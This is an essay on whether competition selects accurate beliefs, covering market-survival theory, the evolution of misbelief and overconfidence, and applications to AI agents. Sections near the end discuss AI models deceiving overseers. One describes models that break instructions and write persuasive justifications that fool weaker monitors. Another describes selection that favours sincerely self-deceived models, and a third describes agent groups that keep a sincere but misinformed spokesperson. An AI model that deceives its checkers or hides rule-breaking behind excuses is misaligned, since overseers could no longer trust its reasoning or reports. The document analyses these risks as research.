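(1/t) × log(u′A / u′B) → sB − sA, where s = log β − relative entropy

Blume and Easley call s the trader's survival index. If B has the higher index, the ratio of A's marginal utility to B's grows without limit. B's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because B can't consume more than the whole economy contains, so A's must rise to infinity. That happens only if A's consumption falls to zero. Every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes in this sense, however rich it was at the start.

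The shape of the payoff function affects how fast a trader's consumption falls, but not whether it falls to zero. This is because the function appears only on the left-hand side, and every payoff function that fits the assumptions has infinite marginal utility only at zero consumption.

A trader can vanish even if it has an income in every period, because it can sell that income in advance. Blume and Easley explain that if a trader is sure an event happens half the time in the long run, it considers a history in which the event happens 60% of the time practically impossible. The trader will therefore sell its claims to wealth in such histories to get more wealth in the ones it expects. If the true chance is 60%, it has sold its claims in the histories that actually occur.

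This is the closest thing to a proof that competition selects beliefs and leaves goals open. If the charity's agent and the collector's agent have the same discount factor and equally accurate beliefs, neither will drive out the other, even if their payoff functions have very different shapes. But competition does select for patience, which is a value in the wider sense that includes how an agent weighs its goals. This could also affect which final goals survive, because an agent that wants to save as many lives as possible this year has less reason to be patient than one that wants the largest possible stamp collection a century from now.

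An impatient trader that vanishes no longer has any influence on the market, but it may have got exactly what it wanted. It preferred to consume early and gave up later wealth to do so.

### Wealth shares as probabilities

Suppose every trader has the same discount factor and a logarithmic payoff function, so that doubling consumption always adds the same amount to the payoff. Blume and Easley show that each trader then invests a fixed share of its wealth in every period and divides the investment between contracts in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is to pay. A trader that thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening spends 60% of its investment on the contract that pays if the event happens and 40% on the contract that pays if it doesn't.

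The price of a contract then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If two equally rich traders believe 0.6 and 0.5, the price is 0.55. When the event happens, each trader's share of total wealth changes as follows:

new share = old share × belief / price

The trader who believed 0.6 now has a share of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 54.5%. If the event hadn't happened, its share would have been 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.45, or about 44.4%.

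This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A statistician who initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5 would, after seeing the event once, put the probability that it is 0.6 at 54.5%. After this and every later observation, her probabilities would match the traders' shares of wealth, and her forecast would equal the market price. The market price therefore responds to evidence just as an ideal statistician's forecast would, even though none of the traders ever changes its mind.

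A market can only select among the beliefs its traders start with. If three traders put the probability of an event at 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6, the price settles at 0.55, the belief with the lowest relative entropy with respect to the truth. Blume and Easley (2006) conclude in *The Market Organism* that in the long run, prices in such a market reflect only as much information as the best-informed trader has.

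Blume and Easley also found that the price may never settle if several traders tie for the highest index. If an event's true chance is 0.6, a trader who believes it is 0.5 and one who believes it is about 0.695 have almost exactly the same relative entropy. If their indices tied exactly and they had no other rivals, each would own nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, and the price would keep swinging between their beliefs. When there are at least four possible events, a trader can vanish despite tying for the highest index if its beliefs lie between those of its rivals, in a geometric sense that Blume and Easley define. Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but traders with nearly equal indices could produce similar swings for a long time.

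Traders who learn from experience can also drive one another out of the market. In a working paper, Blume and Easley show that the market favours Bayesian learners who consider the truth possible, and among these, the ones with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. All of them learn the truth eventually, but those with more to estimate make worse forecasts in the meantime. This selection is weak. With logarithmic payoffs, one extra unknown makes a trader's relative wealth fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so the total time elapsed must quadruple for that wealth to halve again.

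Accuracy may also cost money. Emanuela Sciubba studied a market in which traders could pay for information, and found that those who did not pay still survived. Prices in such a market reveal part of what the informed traders have paid to learn, so the uninformed can benefit without paying.

### Patience against accuracy

Because the index adds patience to accuracy, a patient trader can afford to be wrong. Suppose that the true chance of an event is 0.6 and that two traders have these characteristics:

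| Trader | Belief | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0.0201 | −0.0403 |

A has exactly the right belief, but B has the higher index, so B survives, A vanishes, and the price settles at 0.5 instead of 0.6. With logarithmic payoffs, A's wealth relative to B's halves about every 63 periods. B would drive A out with any belief between about 0.48 and 0.71. A newcomer with the correct belief and a discount factor above about 0.9605 could still drive B out, but only if such a trader entered the market.

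The sign of the index may confuse readers who compare sources. In one corollary of *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley wrote that the survivor has the "minimal" index, but they meant the maximal one. Hongjun Yan defines his index with the opposite sign, so in his work the trader with the lowest index survives.

The example assumes one bet in each period to which the traders' discount factors apply. If that period is a year and they bet twice a year, B's false belief lowers its index by 0.0403 a year, while its greater patience raises it by only 0.0311 relative to A's, so A wins. Patience matters most when bets are rare, such as bets on a country's growth over a decade. For automated agents that bet thousands of times a day, even small errors in belief would matter far more than ordinary differences in patience.

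Selection can be very slow. If A and B had equal discount factors and logarithmic payoffs, B's relative wealth would halve about every 34 periods. A trader who put the probability at 0.59 would also vanish eventually, but its relative wealth would take about 3,300 periods to halve. For small errors, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so when the error is a tenth as large, relative wealth takes about a hundred times as long to halve.

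*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) studies investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. If they all have the same preferences, those with false beliefs can't survive in the limit of infinite time, but the paper's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow". For example, suppose growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor expects 2.3%. With logarithmic payoffs, the investor's wealth relative to that of an accurate rival would take about 139 years to halve. The limit result is therefore little help in predicting who will be rich in 20 years if traders' errors are small or they rarely bet on them.

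### Missing markets

Markets can select on beliefs only if traders bet on their disagreements, but real markets don't offer a contract on every event. In an example from Blume and Easley, two equally rich traders buy the same asset from a third. One correctly expects the asset to return double the investment each period, while the other expects triple. The optimist saves more because it expects a better return. The accurate trader can't bet against the optimist, because the only asset available is the one they both want to buy.

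At date t, the accurate trader's share of the two buyers' wealth is

1 / (1 + 1.5^(t − 1))

The accurate trader's share of wealth falls from one-half at date 1 to less than 2% at date 11. The optimist earns no more on each dollar than the accurate trader, but it spends less and so comes to own nearly everything. Blume and Easley admit the example is contrived. In a less extreme version, the optimist vanishes if the traders can also buy the missing contracts.

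The payoff function determines how a trader's saving responds to the return it expects. These two traders save more when they expect a higher return. If they had logarithmic payoffs, they would save the same share of their wealth whatever return they expected, and optimism would give neither an advantage.

Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved more generally that when there are too few contracts to bet on every outcome separately, several different beliefs lead a trader to make exactly the same trades. Suppose that tomorrow may bring sun, rain, snow or hail, but traders can buy only a contract that pays if it is sunny and one that pays whatever happens. A trader that will be equally well off in rain, snow and hail can be badly wrong about how likely each of them is. As long as its three probabilities add up to the right total, it will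 make the same trades as if each were correct, so the error won't make it any poorer.

Such false beliefs don't harm the trader because they don't affect what it does. But Coury and Sciubba also constructed markets in which the surviving false beliefs do influence prices. In these markets, one trader has correct beliefs and the other has false beliefs and is more impatient, yet both survive. If the second trader corrected its beliefs, prices would change and it might no longer survive. In a complete market, the second trader, with its false beliefs, would have the lower index and vanish.

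Incomplete markets can even drive out a patient trader with correct beliefs. Beker and Chattopadhyay found such a case in a market where the only assets were money and one risky asset. In incomplete markets, beliefs and patience alone don't determine who survives, and nobody has a general rule for what does. This doesn't mean that these markets generally reward error. Blume and Easley note Sandroni's finding that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic payoffs still have an advantage when markets are incomplete.

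### Growth and attitudes to risk

The proof of the survival index also assumed that total resources are bounded. If the economy grows for ever, B's consumption can too, so B's marginal utility can fall to zero and A no longer has to vanish when the ratio of their marginal utilities grows. Blume and Easley work out what happens for a common family of payoff functions, in which one number, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A logarithmic payoff has γ = 1. With a steady growth rate g, the index becomes

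log β − relative entropy + (1 − γ) × g

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a period and two traders are equally patient. One has the correct belief, 0.6, and γ = 1. The other has a belief of 0.54 and γ = 0.5. The second trader's error lowers its index by 0.0073, but its lower γ raises the index by 0.0099, so the second trader drives out the accurate one.

The number γ is usually called risk aversion, but it matters here because a trader with a high γ dislikes large differences in its consumption between periods. If it expects to be richer later, it wants to spend some of that wealth now, so it saves less. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even in an economy with no uncertainty. If the economy shrinks, traders with a high γ have the advantage instead. Yan's index includes γ for the same reason, and he found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with seriously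 false beliefs dominate the market.

Attitudes to risk also affect how traders bet. If a trader with γ = 0.5 knows that an event has a chance of 0.6 and can bet on or against it at even odds, it will put about 69% of its stake on the event. A trader with logarithmic payoffs would bet this way only if it believed the chance was 69%. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) calls this 69% the first trader's effective belief. Although the first trader knows the true chance, its wealth grows as if it held this mistaken belief. If both traders saved the same share of their wealth, the first trader would fall behind a logarithmic trader who believed the chance was 0.55.

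Blume and Easley found in 1992 that when all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all of it. Sandroni recounts that if nobody follows that rule, the richest traders may not have the most accurate beliefs. When saving rates are equal, the market therefore selects for a particular attitude to risk.

Risk attitudes don't affect survival in the original theorem because its traders also choose how much to save. In the standard model, a single parameter, γ, determines both how much risk a trader takes and how willing it is to shift consumption over time. Dindo shows that the effects on betting and saving then cancel exactly, so survival depends only on the trader's discount factor and the accuracy of its actual beliefs. But someone may strongly dislike risk and still be willing to save this year and spend next year. Economists represent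 such people with Epstein–Zin preferences, which use separate parameters for the two attitudes, so the effects no longer cancel.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two types of trader who have the same preferences of this kind but disagree about how fast the economy grows. He found that the less accurate type can dominate, or both types can survive, across broad ranges of plausible values. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture that works through his equations, separates three effects:

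- Optimists hold more of the risky asset, so they earn more of the extra return that it pays for its risk.
- Their larger positions make their wealth more volatile, which slows its long-run growth.
- They expect a higher return than accurate traders do, which may lead them to save either more or less.

The third effect disappears if a trader saves the same share of its wealth whatever return it expects. Suppose that this is so, that both types have a risk aversion of 5, and that the standard deviation of yearly growth is 3 percentage points. One type knows the true average growth rate and the other overestimates it. The formulas that QuantEcon derives then give these outcomes:

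| Optimists' error about average yearly growth | Outcome in the long run |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.4 percentage points | The optimists own everything |
| Between about 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points | Both types survive |
| More than about 3.6 percentage points | The accurate traders own everything |

Mild optimists win because their optimism offsets their caution. Traders with a risk aversion of 5 hold less of the risky asset than the amount that would make their wealth grow fastest, and optimism leads them to hold more, which brings them closer to that amount. When the optimists' error is moderate, both they and accurate traders do better when their own type is rare. If optimists own nearly everything, they push up the risky asset's price, and accurate traders gain by holding less of it. If accurate traders own nearly everything, the price is low enough for optimists to recover.

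According to QuantEcon, both types can survive only if traders' risk aversion is greater than the inverse of a measure of their willingness to shift consumption over time. When risk aversion is below that level, chance may decide which type takes over. Dindo found all these outcomes in his own models and showed that they persist after small changes to beliefs, attitudes to risk or economic growth.

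This is a serious problem for the claim that markets select on beliefs but not on values. The original theorem relies on a single number describing two different attitudes, and there is no obvious reason why a human or artificial trader should have preferences like that. Without that assumption, whether an error drives a trader out of the market can depend on the trader's attitude to risk, so the market selects on beliefs and preferences together.

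### Luck in large crowds

Errors can also persist when the market contains many traders who are wrong in different ways. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders" who misjudge how much the returns on their investments vary. These traders take too much risk, which can earn them a higher expected return than rational investors. In the model, noise traders can come to own most of the wealth with a probability close to one, even though they also consume more.

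Blume and Easley object that noise traders in this model don't affect prices, so they aren't really trading with the rational investors. If noise traders dominated a real market, prices would reflect their errors, and better-informed traders might be able to exploit them. Blume and Easley also object that average results can differ from typical ones. For example, a gamble that is equally likely to triple a trader's wealth or cut it to a fifth has an average gain of 60%. But a trader who plays repeatedly will typically lose about 23% a round, because one win and one loss together leave it with three-fifths of what it had.

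An infinite crowd of such gamblers always includes enough lucky ones for total wealth to keep growing by 60% a round, but any finite crowd eventually becomes poor. Blume and Easley argue that De Long and colleagues reached their conclusion by letting the number of traders go to infinity before letting time do so. Since real markets have a finite number of traders, Blume and Easley are right to let time go to infinity first when studying the very long run. A large crowd of reckless traders could still grow richer for many rounds before becoming poor.

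In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) found a case in which lucky traders beat knowledgeable ones even though markets are complete, resources are bounded and the traders set the prices. The traders bet on the colour of balls drawn at random from an urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see what is in the urn, so they always know the true chance of drawing red. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about that chance, and for every value between 0 and 1 there is a trader who believes it.

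The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it is equally likely to settle at any value. Suppose it settles at 0.73. The unskilled trader who always believed 0.73 has been betting since the first draw as if the final proportion were already known. The skilled traders could not know it and had to follow the urn's changing contents. If the proportion had settled at a different value, a different unskilled trader would have been lucky.

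Massari shows that the unskilled traders as a group bet as if they had correct beliefs, so the group that saves more wins. If γ is below 1, the unskilled traders save more, because each expects a high return in the histories they think likely, and the skilled traders vanish. The same formula implies that the skilled traders win if γ is above 1. The market again selects partly on preferences, although it wouldn't if there were only a few types of trader.

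The result requires a trader for every possible belief. With a finite number of traders, even the luckiest unskilled trader would be slightly wrong, and the skilled traders would eventually win, though perhaps only after a very long time. But in Massari's model, the prices of short-lived contracts become accurate even when the skilled traders vanish, because the remaining wealth belongs to traders whose fixed beliefs happen to match the proportion in the urn. Someone who saw only these prices might wrongly conclude that the well-informed traders had won.

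## When is a false belief an advantage?

False beliefs can help traders by luck, as with Massari's unskilled trader, or systematically, as with Borovička's mild optimists. Psychologists and philosophers have also looked for systematically useful false beliefs in people, and most of the examples they propose depend on some limitation in the believer, such as a face that reveals lies or a habit of deciding without weighing the stakes. Whether competition would favour false beliefs in AI systems therefore depends largely on whether those systems have the same limitations.

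### Three tests for a useful misbelief

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett sort false beliefs, or misbeliefs, by origin. Some come from a belief-forming system that has broken down, as when a patient with dementia takes his own reflection for a stranger. Others come from a working system whose limits have persisted through evolution, as when a skilled liar fools a sensible person. McKay and Dennett ask whether a working system also produces misbeliefs because they are useful. An adaptive misbelief is a false belief that benefits its holder because of its content, not by accident.

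"The Evolution of Misbelief" sets three tests for whether a false belief is an advantage. First, the benefit must be systematic. Stich imagined a man called Harry who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. He would have survived if he had falsely believed that it left at 8:45, but selection can't act on a single lucky accident. Second, the state must be a real belief rather than a cautious policy. People look before crossing a quiet road because a car might be coming, even if they don't believe one is. Third, the false belief itself must help, not only the system that produces it. A sensitive smoke alarm is better than one that misses fires, but its false alarms have no benefit of their own.

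Most proposed examples of advantageous false beliefs are unconvincing. Delusions may comfort people, but McKay and Dennett found no good evidence that having delusions helps people leave more descendants. On the explanation they favour, placebos work because the body puts more resources into healing when there are signs that help has arrived. Those signs were usually reliable in the past, so the response to a sham pill is a by-product of a response to real help. Belief in a watchful god might restrain selfishness, but when they wrote, experiments had not shown that the belief was responsible for the effect.

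Only positive illusions qualify as advantageous false beliefs. These are inflated views of one's own abilities, one's control over events, one's future or the people one loves. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth. Such illusions may help couples stay together long enough to raise children. The most striking evidence comes from a study of gay men diagnosed with AIDS in the late 1980s. Those who accepted most realistically that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms. This is still fairly weak evidence that illusions prolong life, because some men may have sensed a decline that those measures missed, in which case their illness would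 explain their acceptance.

### Objections from both sides

Several commentators thought even this modest conclusion was too strong. Kruger, Chan and Roese pointed out that people overrate themselves at easy things, like riding a bicycle, but underrate themselves at hard ones, like telling a good joke. College students think they are more likely than the average student to live past 70 but less likely to live past 100. This looks more like a failure to consider that easy things are easy for everyone than a helpful bias. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, added that a few drivers cause most accidents, so most drivers who call themselves better than average are right. McKay and Dennett answered in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* that people also overrate themselves on traits that follow a normal distribution, where only half of people can be above average.

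Ruth Millikan asked why selection would produce a false belief to make people try harder when it could have improved their motivation instead. This objection is even stronger for AI systems, because developers can change how long an agent persists. Suppose a coding agent thinks that another hour's work has a 10% chance of fixing a bug, and the fix is worth 50 times what the hour costs. That 10% chance is enough to justify continuing. If the agent gives up anyway, its developers should improve its rule for when to stop.

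Language models may still have a weaker version of the human problem. What a model writes becomes part of its own input, so if it writes that a task is probably hopeless, it might give up sooner. An optimistic note could help it keep trying, but so could training it to persist after an honest forecast of likely failure.

Other commentators thought McKay and Dennett had been too strict. Haselton and Buss objected that misbeliefs may have evolved even where something else could have done the same job, just as humans sweat even though dogs cool themselves by panting. Ackerman, Shapiro and Maner argued that a misbelief can also benefit the person who holds it by changing how other people behave. For example, if women underestimate how committed men are, suitors may have to put more effort into courtship. McKay and Dennett found this kind of case more promising than the claim that people need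 false beliefs to motivate themselves.

Their reply also explains why useful misbeliefs should be rare. Someone who doesn't know their alarm clock is ten minutes fast will get up early for a few days and then start allowing for the error. In the same way, a mind that can check its sources learns to discount one that always exaggerates. An AI agent that compares its past forecasts with the results would easily correct its own optimism, unless it gained something by keeping it.

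Two of the commentators, Schloss and Murray, suggested that a robot could have radically false beliefs and still behave well. In reply, McKay and Dennett imagine a programmer who replaces "cliff" with "street" and "go left" with "jump" throughout a working robot's code. The robot still turns left at cliffs. McKay and Dennett conclude that its beliefs are still mostly true, because the meaning of an internal label depends on its connections to the world and to other labels. The same reasoning counts against Plantinga's example of Paul, because if Paul's desires cancelled out all his errors, there would be little reason to describe his beliefs as false.

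### Unequal costs of error

Haselton and Buss's error management theory starts from the same point as Stich's mushroom example, that some errors do more harm than others. A smoke alarm can sound when there is no fire, at a cost F, or stay silent when there is one, at a cost M. If the probability of fire is p, sounding costs (1 − p) × F on average and silence costs p × M. The alarm should therefore sound whenever

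p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed fire does 1,000. The alarm should then sound whenever the probability of fire is above about 0.1%. If a certain amount of smoke means fire 2% of the time, sounding does 0.98 units of harm on average and silence does 20. The alarm should therefore sound, even though it will be wrong 49 times out of 50. An agent can follow this policy without holding a false belief, as can the forager who leaves a mushroom that is probably safe.

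Suppose an agent can act only on what it considers more likely than not. To get out of bed at the right times, it has to multiply the odds of fire by 1,000, which turns 2% into about 95%. It then responds to smoke exactly as the accurate agent does, but the same belief can lead it to make other decisions badly. If jumping out of the window does 100 units of harm when there is no fire, and staying inside does 1,000 when there is, jumping makes sense only if the chance of fire is above 9%. The accurate agent puts the chance at 2% and gets up to look, while the biased agent puts it at 95% and jumps.

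McKay and Efferson argue in *The subtleties of error management* (2010) that error management theory often fails to distinguish biased beliefs from biased behaviour. If only behaviour is biased, the theory may be just a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to weigh outcomes by their probability and value. It adds something new only if something limits the agent's ability to estimate probabilities accurately.

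A biased belief is probably less demanding than an accurate belief paired with a cautious policy when the agent can't easily combine probabilities with stakes, the stakes rarely change, and the belief affects only one kind of decision. Dominic Johnson, another of the commentators, thought that evolution faced such limits. He suggested that fear of the gods may have been a less demanding or more readily available way to make people prudent than careful calculation. Johnson et al. (2013) likewise gave reasons why humans would have needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively. McKay and Dennett consider the matter unsettled until someone can compare the demands of the different mental mechanisms.

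A capable language model can write down a probability and multiply it by the stakes in a few dozen tokens, although even that may be too many in a market that charges for every word, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built. A small system that has to answer in a single step is more like a simple animal, but engineers can leave its estimated probability unchanged and set the threshold for action separately.

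Scoring an AI system only on its final label can train it to give labels that are probably false. If a missed fraud counts 100 times as heavily as a false accusation, a fraud detector will learn to label a payment "fraud" even when the chance of fraud is only 2%. The label is a decision, and it will mislead anyone who reads it as a belief that the payment is fraudulent.

### The overconfidence model

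Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, asked whether overconfidence could survive competition with accurate self-assessment. In their model, two contestants each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that contestant gets r without a fight. If both do, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one also gets r. Each contestant sees its rival's strength with some random error, and it claims the resource if

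own strength + k > rival's strength + error

The number k is its bias. An accurate contestant has k = 0, and an overconfident one has a positive k.

To see why overconfidence can win, take a population of accurate contestants and suppose that one of them meets a rival who looks exactly as strong as itself. Half the time, the rival's own errors lead it to stay away, and claiming brings r. The other half of the time they fight, and the claimant pays c and wins with some probability w. On average, claiming is therefore worth

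½ × r + ½ × (w × r − c)

Claiming against a rival who looks equally strong brings a gain on average when r/c is greater than 1 / (1 + w), where r is the value of the prize, c is the loss from a fight and w is the chance of beating a rival who also claims. This chance is below one-half because a rival that decides to claim is more likely to be the stronger of the two. With normally distributed errors, w lies between a quarter and a half, so the threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.8. If r is 10, c is 5 and w is 0.3, claiming brings an average gain of 4. When the average gain is positive, claiming is also worthwhile against rivals who look slightly stronger, which overconfident contestants do but accurate ones never do.

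Johnson and Fowler's simulations match this calculation. When errors are normally distributed, the only stable single-type population is overconfident if r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfident if it is below. Accurate contestants can persist only when costs and benefits balance exactly. Selection favours a stronger bias when errors are larger.

The 0.7 threshold depends on the model's assumptions. In a version from the paper's July 2011 revision, where all errors are the same size, overconfidence is the only stable outcome when r/c is above 1.5. Between one-third and 1.5, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident contestants can persist, and so can an accurate population if the errors are small enough. In the version with normally distributed errors, the threshold falls to 0.45 if a contest harms winners only a fifth as much as losers.

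Selection for overconfidence can also leave everyone worse off. In the version with errors of one size, suppose the errors are very large and the resource is worth 1.6 times the damage from a fight. Members of an overconfident population gain an average of 0.3 times that damage per contest, whereas members of an accurate population would gain 0.35. The accurate population still can't last, because an overconfident newcomer would gain about 0.63.

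The accurate contestants lose because, in the model, they can't take r or c into account. They have to claim when they think they are stronger and hold back when they don't, whatever the stakes. A contestant with accurate beliefs that also weighed the stakes would know when to challenge a stronger-looking rival. The "Truth" organism in the fitness-beats-truth theorem had a similar handicap. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that overconfident contestants behave as if calculating the expected value of a risky choice, and describe overconfidence as a shortcut that avoids this more demanding calculation. *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall and colleagues, 2013) criticised explanations of this kind for paying too little attention to the difference between biased beliefs and biased outcomes, and to what prevents brains from reasoning optimally.

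An AI bidding agent can usually calculate whether a claim is worth the risk, so it doesn't need overconfidence as a shortcut. But if the ratio of the resource's value (r) to the penalty for conflict (c) never changed during training, an accurate agent with a bold policy and an overconfident agent would have earned the same scores, and training could have produced either. A developer could tell them apart by raising the penalty for conflict. The accurate agent would back off if it had learned to weigh the stakes, while the overconfident one would keep claiming.

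### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In Johnson and Fowler's model, nobody can see how confident a rival is, so overconfidence doesn't work as a bluff. Robert Trivers proposed a different advantage in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive one another, selection will favour those that can spot deception. That favours deceivers who hide the truth from themselves, because they won't show signs of knowing they are lying. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Trivers added that sincere deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may face milder punishment if caught.

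Critics whom McKay and Dennett discuss point out that an animal can't go and eat food if it believes its own lie about where the food is. Self-deception is therefore an advantage only if the benefit of being harder to catch outweighs the harm from acting on a false belief. Suppose a contractor gains 100 if it exaggerates its skills undetected and loses 50 if a customer catches it. If customers catch 40% of knowing liars but only 10% of sincere boasters, sincerity is worth 0.3 × 150, or 45. A contractor that loses more than 45 because it believes its own boasts and takes on jobs it can't do would be better off lying knowingly. If customers caught sincere boasters as often as knowing liars, the false belief would bring no benefit.

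In 2009, McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for the theory that believing a lie makes it more convincing, and one preliminary study suggested the opposite. McKay, Novello and Taylor had strangers talk briefly and then play a game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a test of self-deception. But the test measured a general trait, so the study doesn't show whether believing a particular lie makes that lie more convincing.

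An AI agent that communicates by text has no face or voice to give away a lie. Developers may still detect one by reading the agent's written reasoning or by looking for signs of deception in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. If they discard every model they catch lying, the models they keep could include both honest ones and ones that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. This would put AI systems under much the same pressure that Trivers described.

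Groups of AI agents could get the benefits of self-deception with fewer of the drawbacks. One agent could keep accurate records while another, which has read only a flattering summary, talks to customers. The second agent would be sincere, and the group would still have accurate information. A single agent may also misjudge its own conduct, as agents misjudged their own honesty in Ying and colleagues' bidding arena.

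### Beliefs that other people reward

A person's opinion about climate change barely affects the climate, but it can greatly affect their friendships. Dan Kahan, who studies public disagreements about science, has argued that it can therefore make sense for individuals to form beliefs that fit their group, even if everyone is worse off as a result. For a false belief to be an advantage in this way, it must do the believer little harm. The group must also be able to tell real belief from lip service, since otherwise a member could repeat the group's opinions while privately holding more accurate ones.

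Shared beliefs can also help when people can't make binding promises. In a commentary that McKay and Dennett discuss, Bulbulia and Sosis suggested that a religious myth can make large-scale cooperation possible by giving everyone the same expectations. The fear of the gods that Johnson describes might have a similar effect. Someone who overestimates the risk of being caught will cheat less, and others who know this can trust that person more.

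Software agents can sometimes commit themselves in other ways, such as putting money in escrow or running a simple program that the other side can inspect. Inspecting a large neural network is much less informative, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour by reading its weights. Agents built on such networks may therefore have the same trouble committing themselves as people do, and a partner might prefer one that seems to believe sincerely that cheats always get caught.

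Language models can often earn social reward with lip service alone, because human raters usually score only their statements.

### Motivated reasoning in language models

People's wishes affect their beliefs mainly through reasoning. Gary Marcus gives the example of smokers who dismiss research on the dangers of smoking because they examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. He thinks positive illusions may be by-products of this tendency, known as motivated reasoning, and of a general habit of clinging to existing beliefs.

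Language models can imitate motivated reasoning. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) told eight models to adopt political and demographic identities. Models with political identities were up to 90% more likely to interpret data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. Prompts intended to remove the bias mostly failed. But the models had learned from text by people who reason this way, and the researchers had asked them to play these parts, so the result is weak evidence about whether competition would favour motivated reasoning.

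Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, address that question more directly. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train certain tendencies into models, then gave the models instructions that conflicted with those tendencies. The models often broke the instructions, and in their written reasoning gave plausible-sounding justifications and played down the possible harm. Most leading reasoning models could detect this when they read the reasoning, but smaller models missed some of it and were occasionally persuaded.

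The smaller models' mistakes suggest how a false justification could become an advantage. If developers use a weak model to check an agent's reasoning, and penalise the agent when the checker flags a problem, a persuasive excuse will protect the rewarded behaviour better than an admission would. This works even if the agent doesn't believe the excuse, and its written reasoning alone can't show whether it does.

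## Do the markets and tests that shape AI systems reward accuracy?

A persuasive excuse helps an agent only if its checker accepts it, and much the same is true of false answers. Competition removes false answers only where someone or something can detect and penalize them. AI systems face several kinds of scoring, which differ greatly in how well they catch and penalize errors.

### Paying for errors or for words

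The arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built is the cleanest test so far, because the researchers set the prices themselves. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where agents paid for errors, and fell to 10% where they paid for the length of their answers. The results diverged because of what the markets charged for, since both were about equally harsh at the start. An agent that gets 37% of its sums right loses an average of 215 units a round if each error costs 500, and an agent that writes 309 tokens per answer loses 209 in the other market. Either agent would use up its starting balance of 1,000 units by the fifth round.

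The evolved instructions are in plain English, so anyone can read what changed. In the market that heavily penalized errors, later prompts included instructions to double-check calculations. Prompts in the market that heavily penalized words came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the market that penalized words, every agent alive at the end descended from the same founder, out of an original 20. An average of about five founding lines survived in the market that penalized errors.

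In the control version, where agents left at random, accuracy rose to 67% and answers grew from 310 tokens to 383. Neither change is statistically significant, but the researchers can't rule out a mutation bias, a tendency for new variants to change in one direction before any selection happens. The language model that reworded the prompts may simply have tended to add advice about working carefully.

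Selection raised accuracy beyond any effect of this bias, because the market that fined errors finished significantly more accurate than the control version. But the bias, if real, accounts for about half of the rise in that market. In the market that charged for words, selection had to overcome the bias, so the fall in accuracy probably understates the strength of selection. Outside the laboratory, if many companies use the same few models to write instructions for new agents, those agents may also change in similar ways whatever their markets reward.

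Most real customers care about both errors and price. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that charged agents for both errors and tokens, but their averages allow a rough estimate. By the end, agents in the market that fined errors wrote 283 more tokens per answer than agents in the other market, and their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. At one unit per token, the extra tokens are worthwhile only if the fine for an error is more than 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. A fine of 200 would therefore favour careless agents, even though it is twice what an agent earns for an answer.

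These answers are only a proxy for beliefs. All the agents ran the same model, so they had the same knowledge, and selection changed how much work they did before answering. An agent that quickly gives a wrong answer probably has no settled belief about it. Still, an agent that never works through problems will be badly informed about anything it has to work out.

### When events decide

In a forecasting contest, nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds right, because events decide. The forecasting website Metaculus has run several tournaments since 2024 in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters put probabilities on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

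100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

If the bots give a 50% chance to an event that happens and the professionals give it 60%, the bots score −18. The same formula describes how wealth moves between traders with logarithmic payoffs. Over many questions, the average score approaches 100 times the amount by which the professionals' relative entropy exceeds the bots'. This difference in relative entropy also determines who survives in a complete market when everyone is equally patient.

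*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. The last column below uses them to estimate how many questions it would take for the bots' wealth to halve relative to the professionals', if both were such traders and bet on every question. The estimate is rough because some questions are numeric or multiple-choice.

| Round | Bots' average score per question | Questions until relative wealth halves |
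|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 8 |
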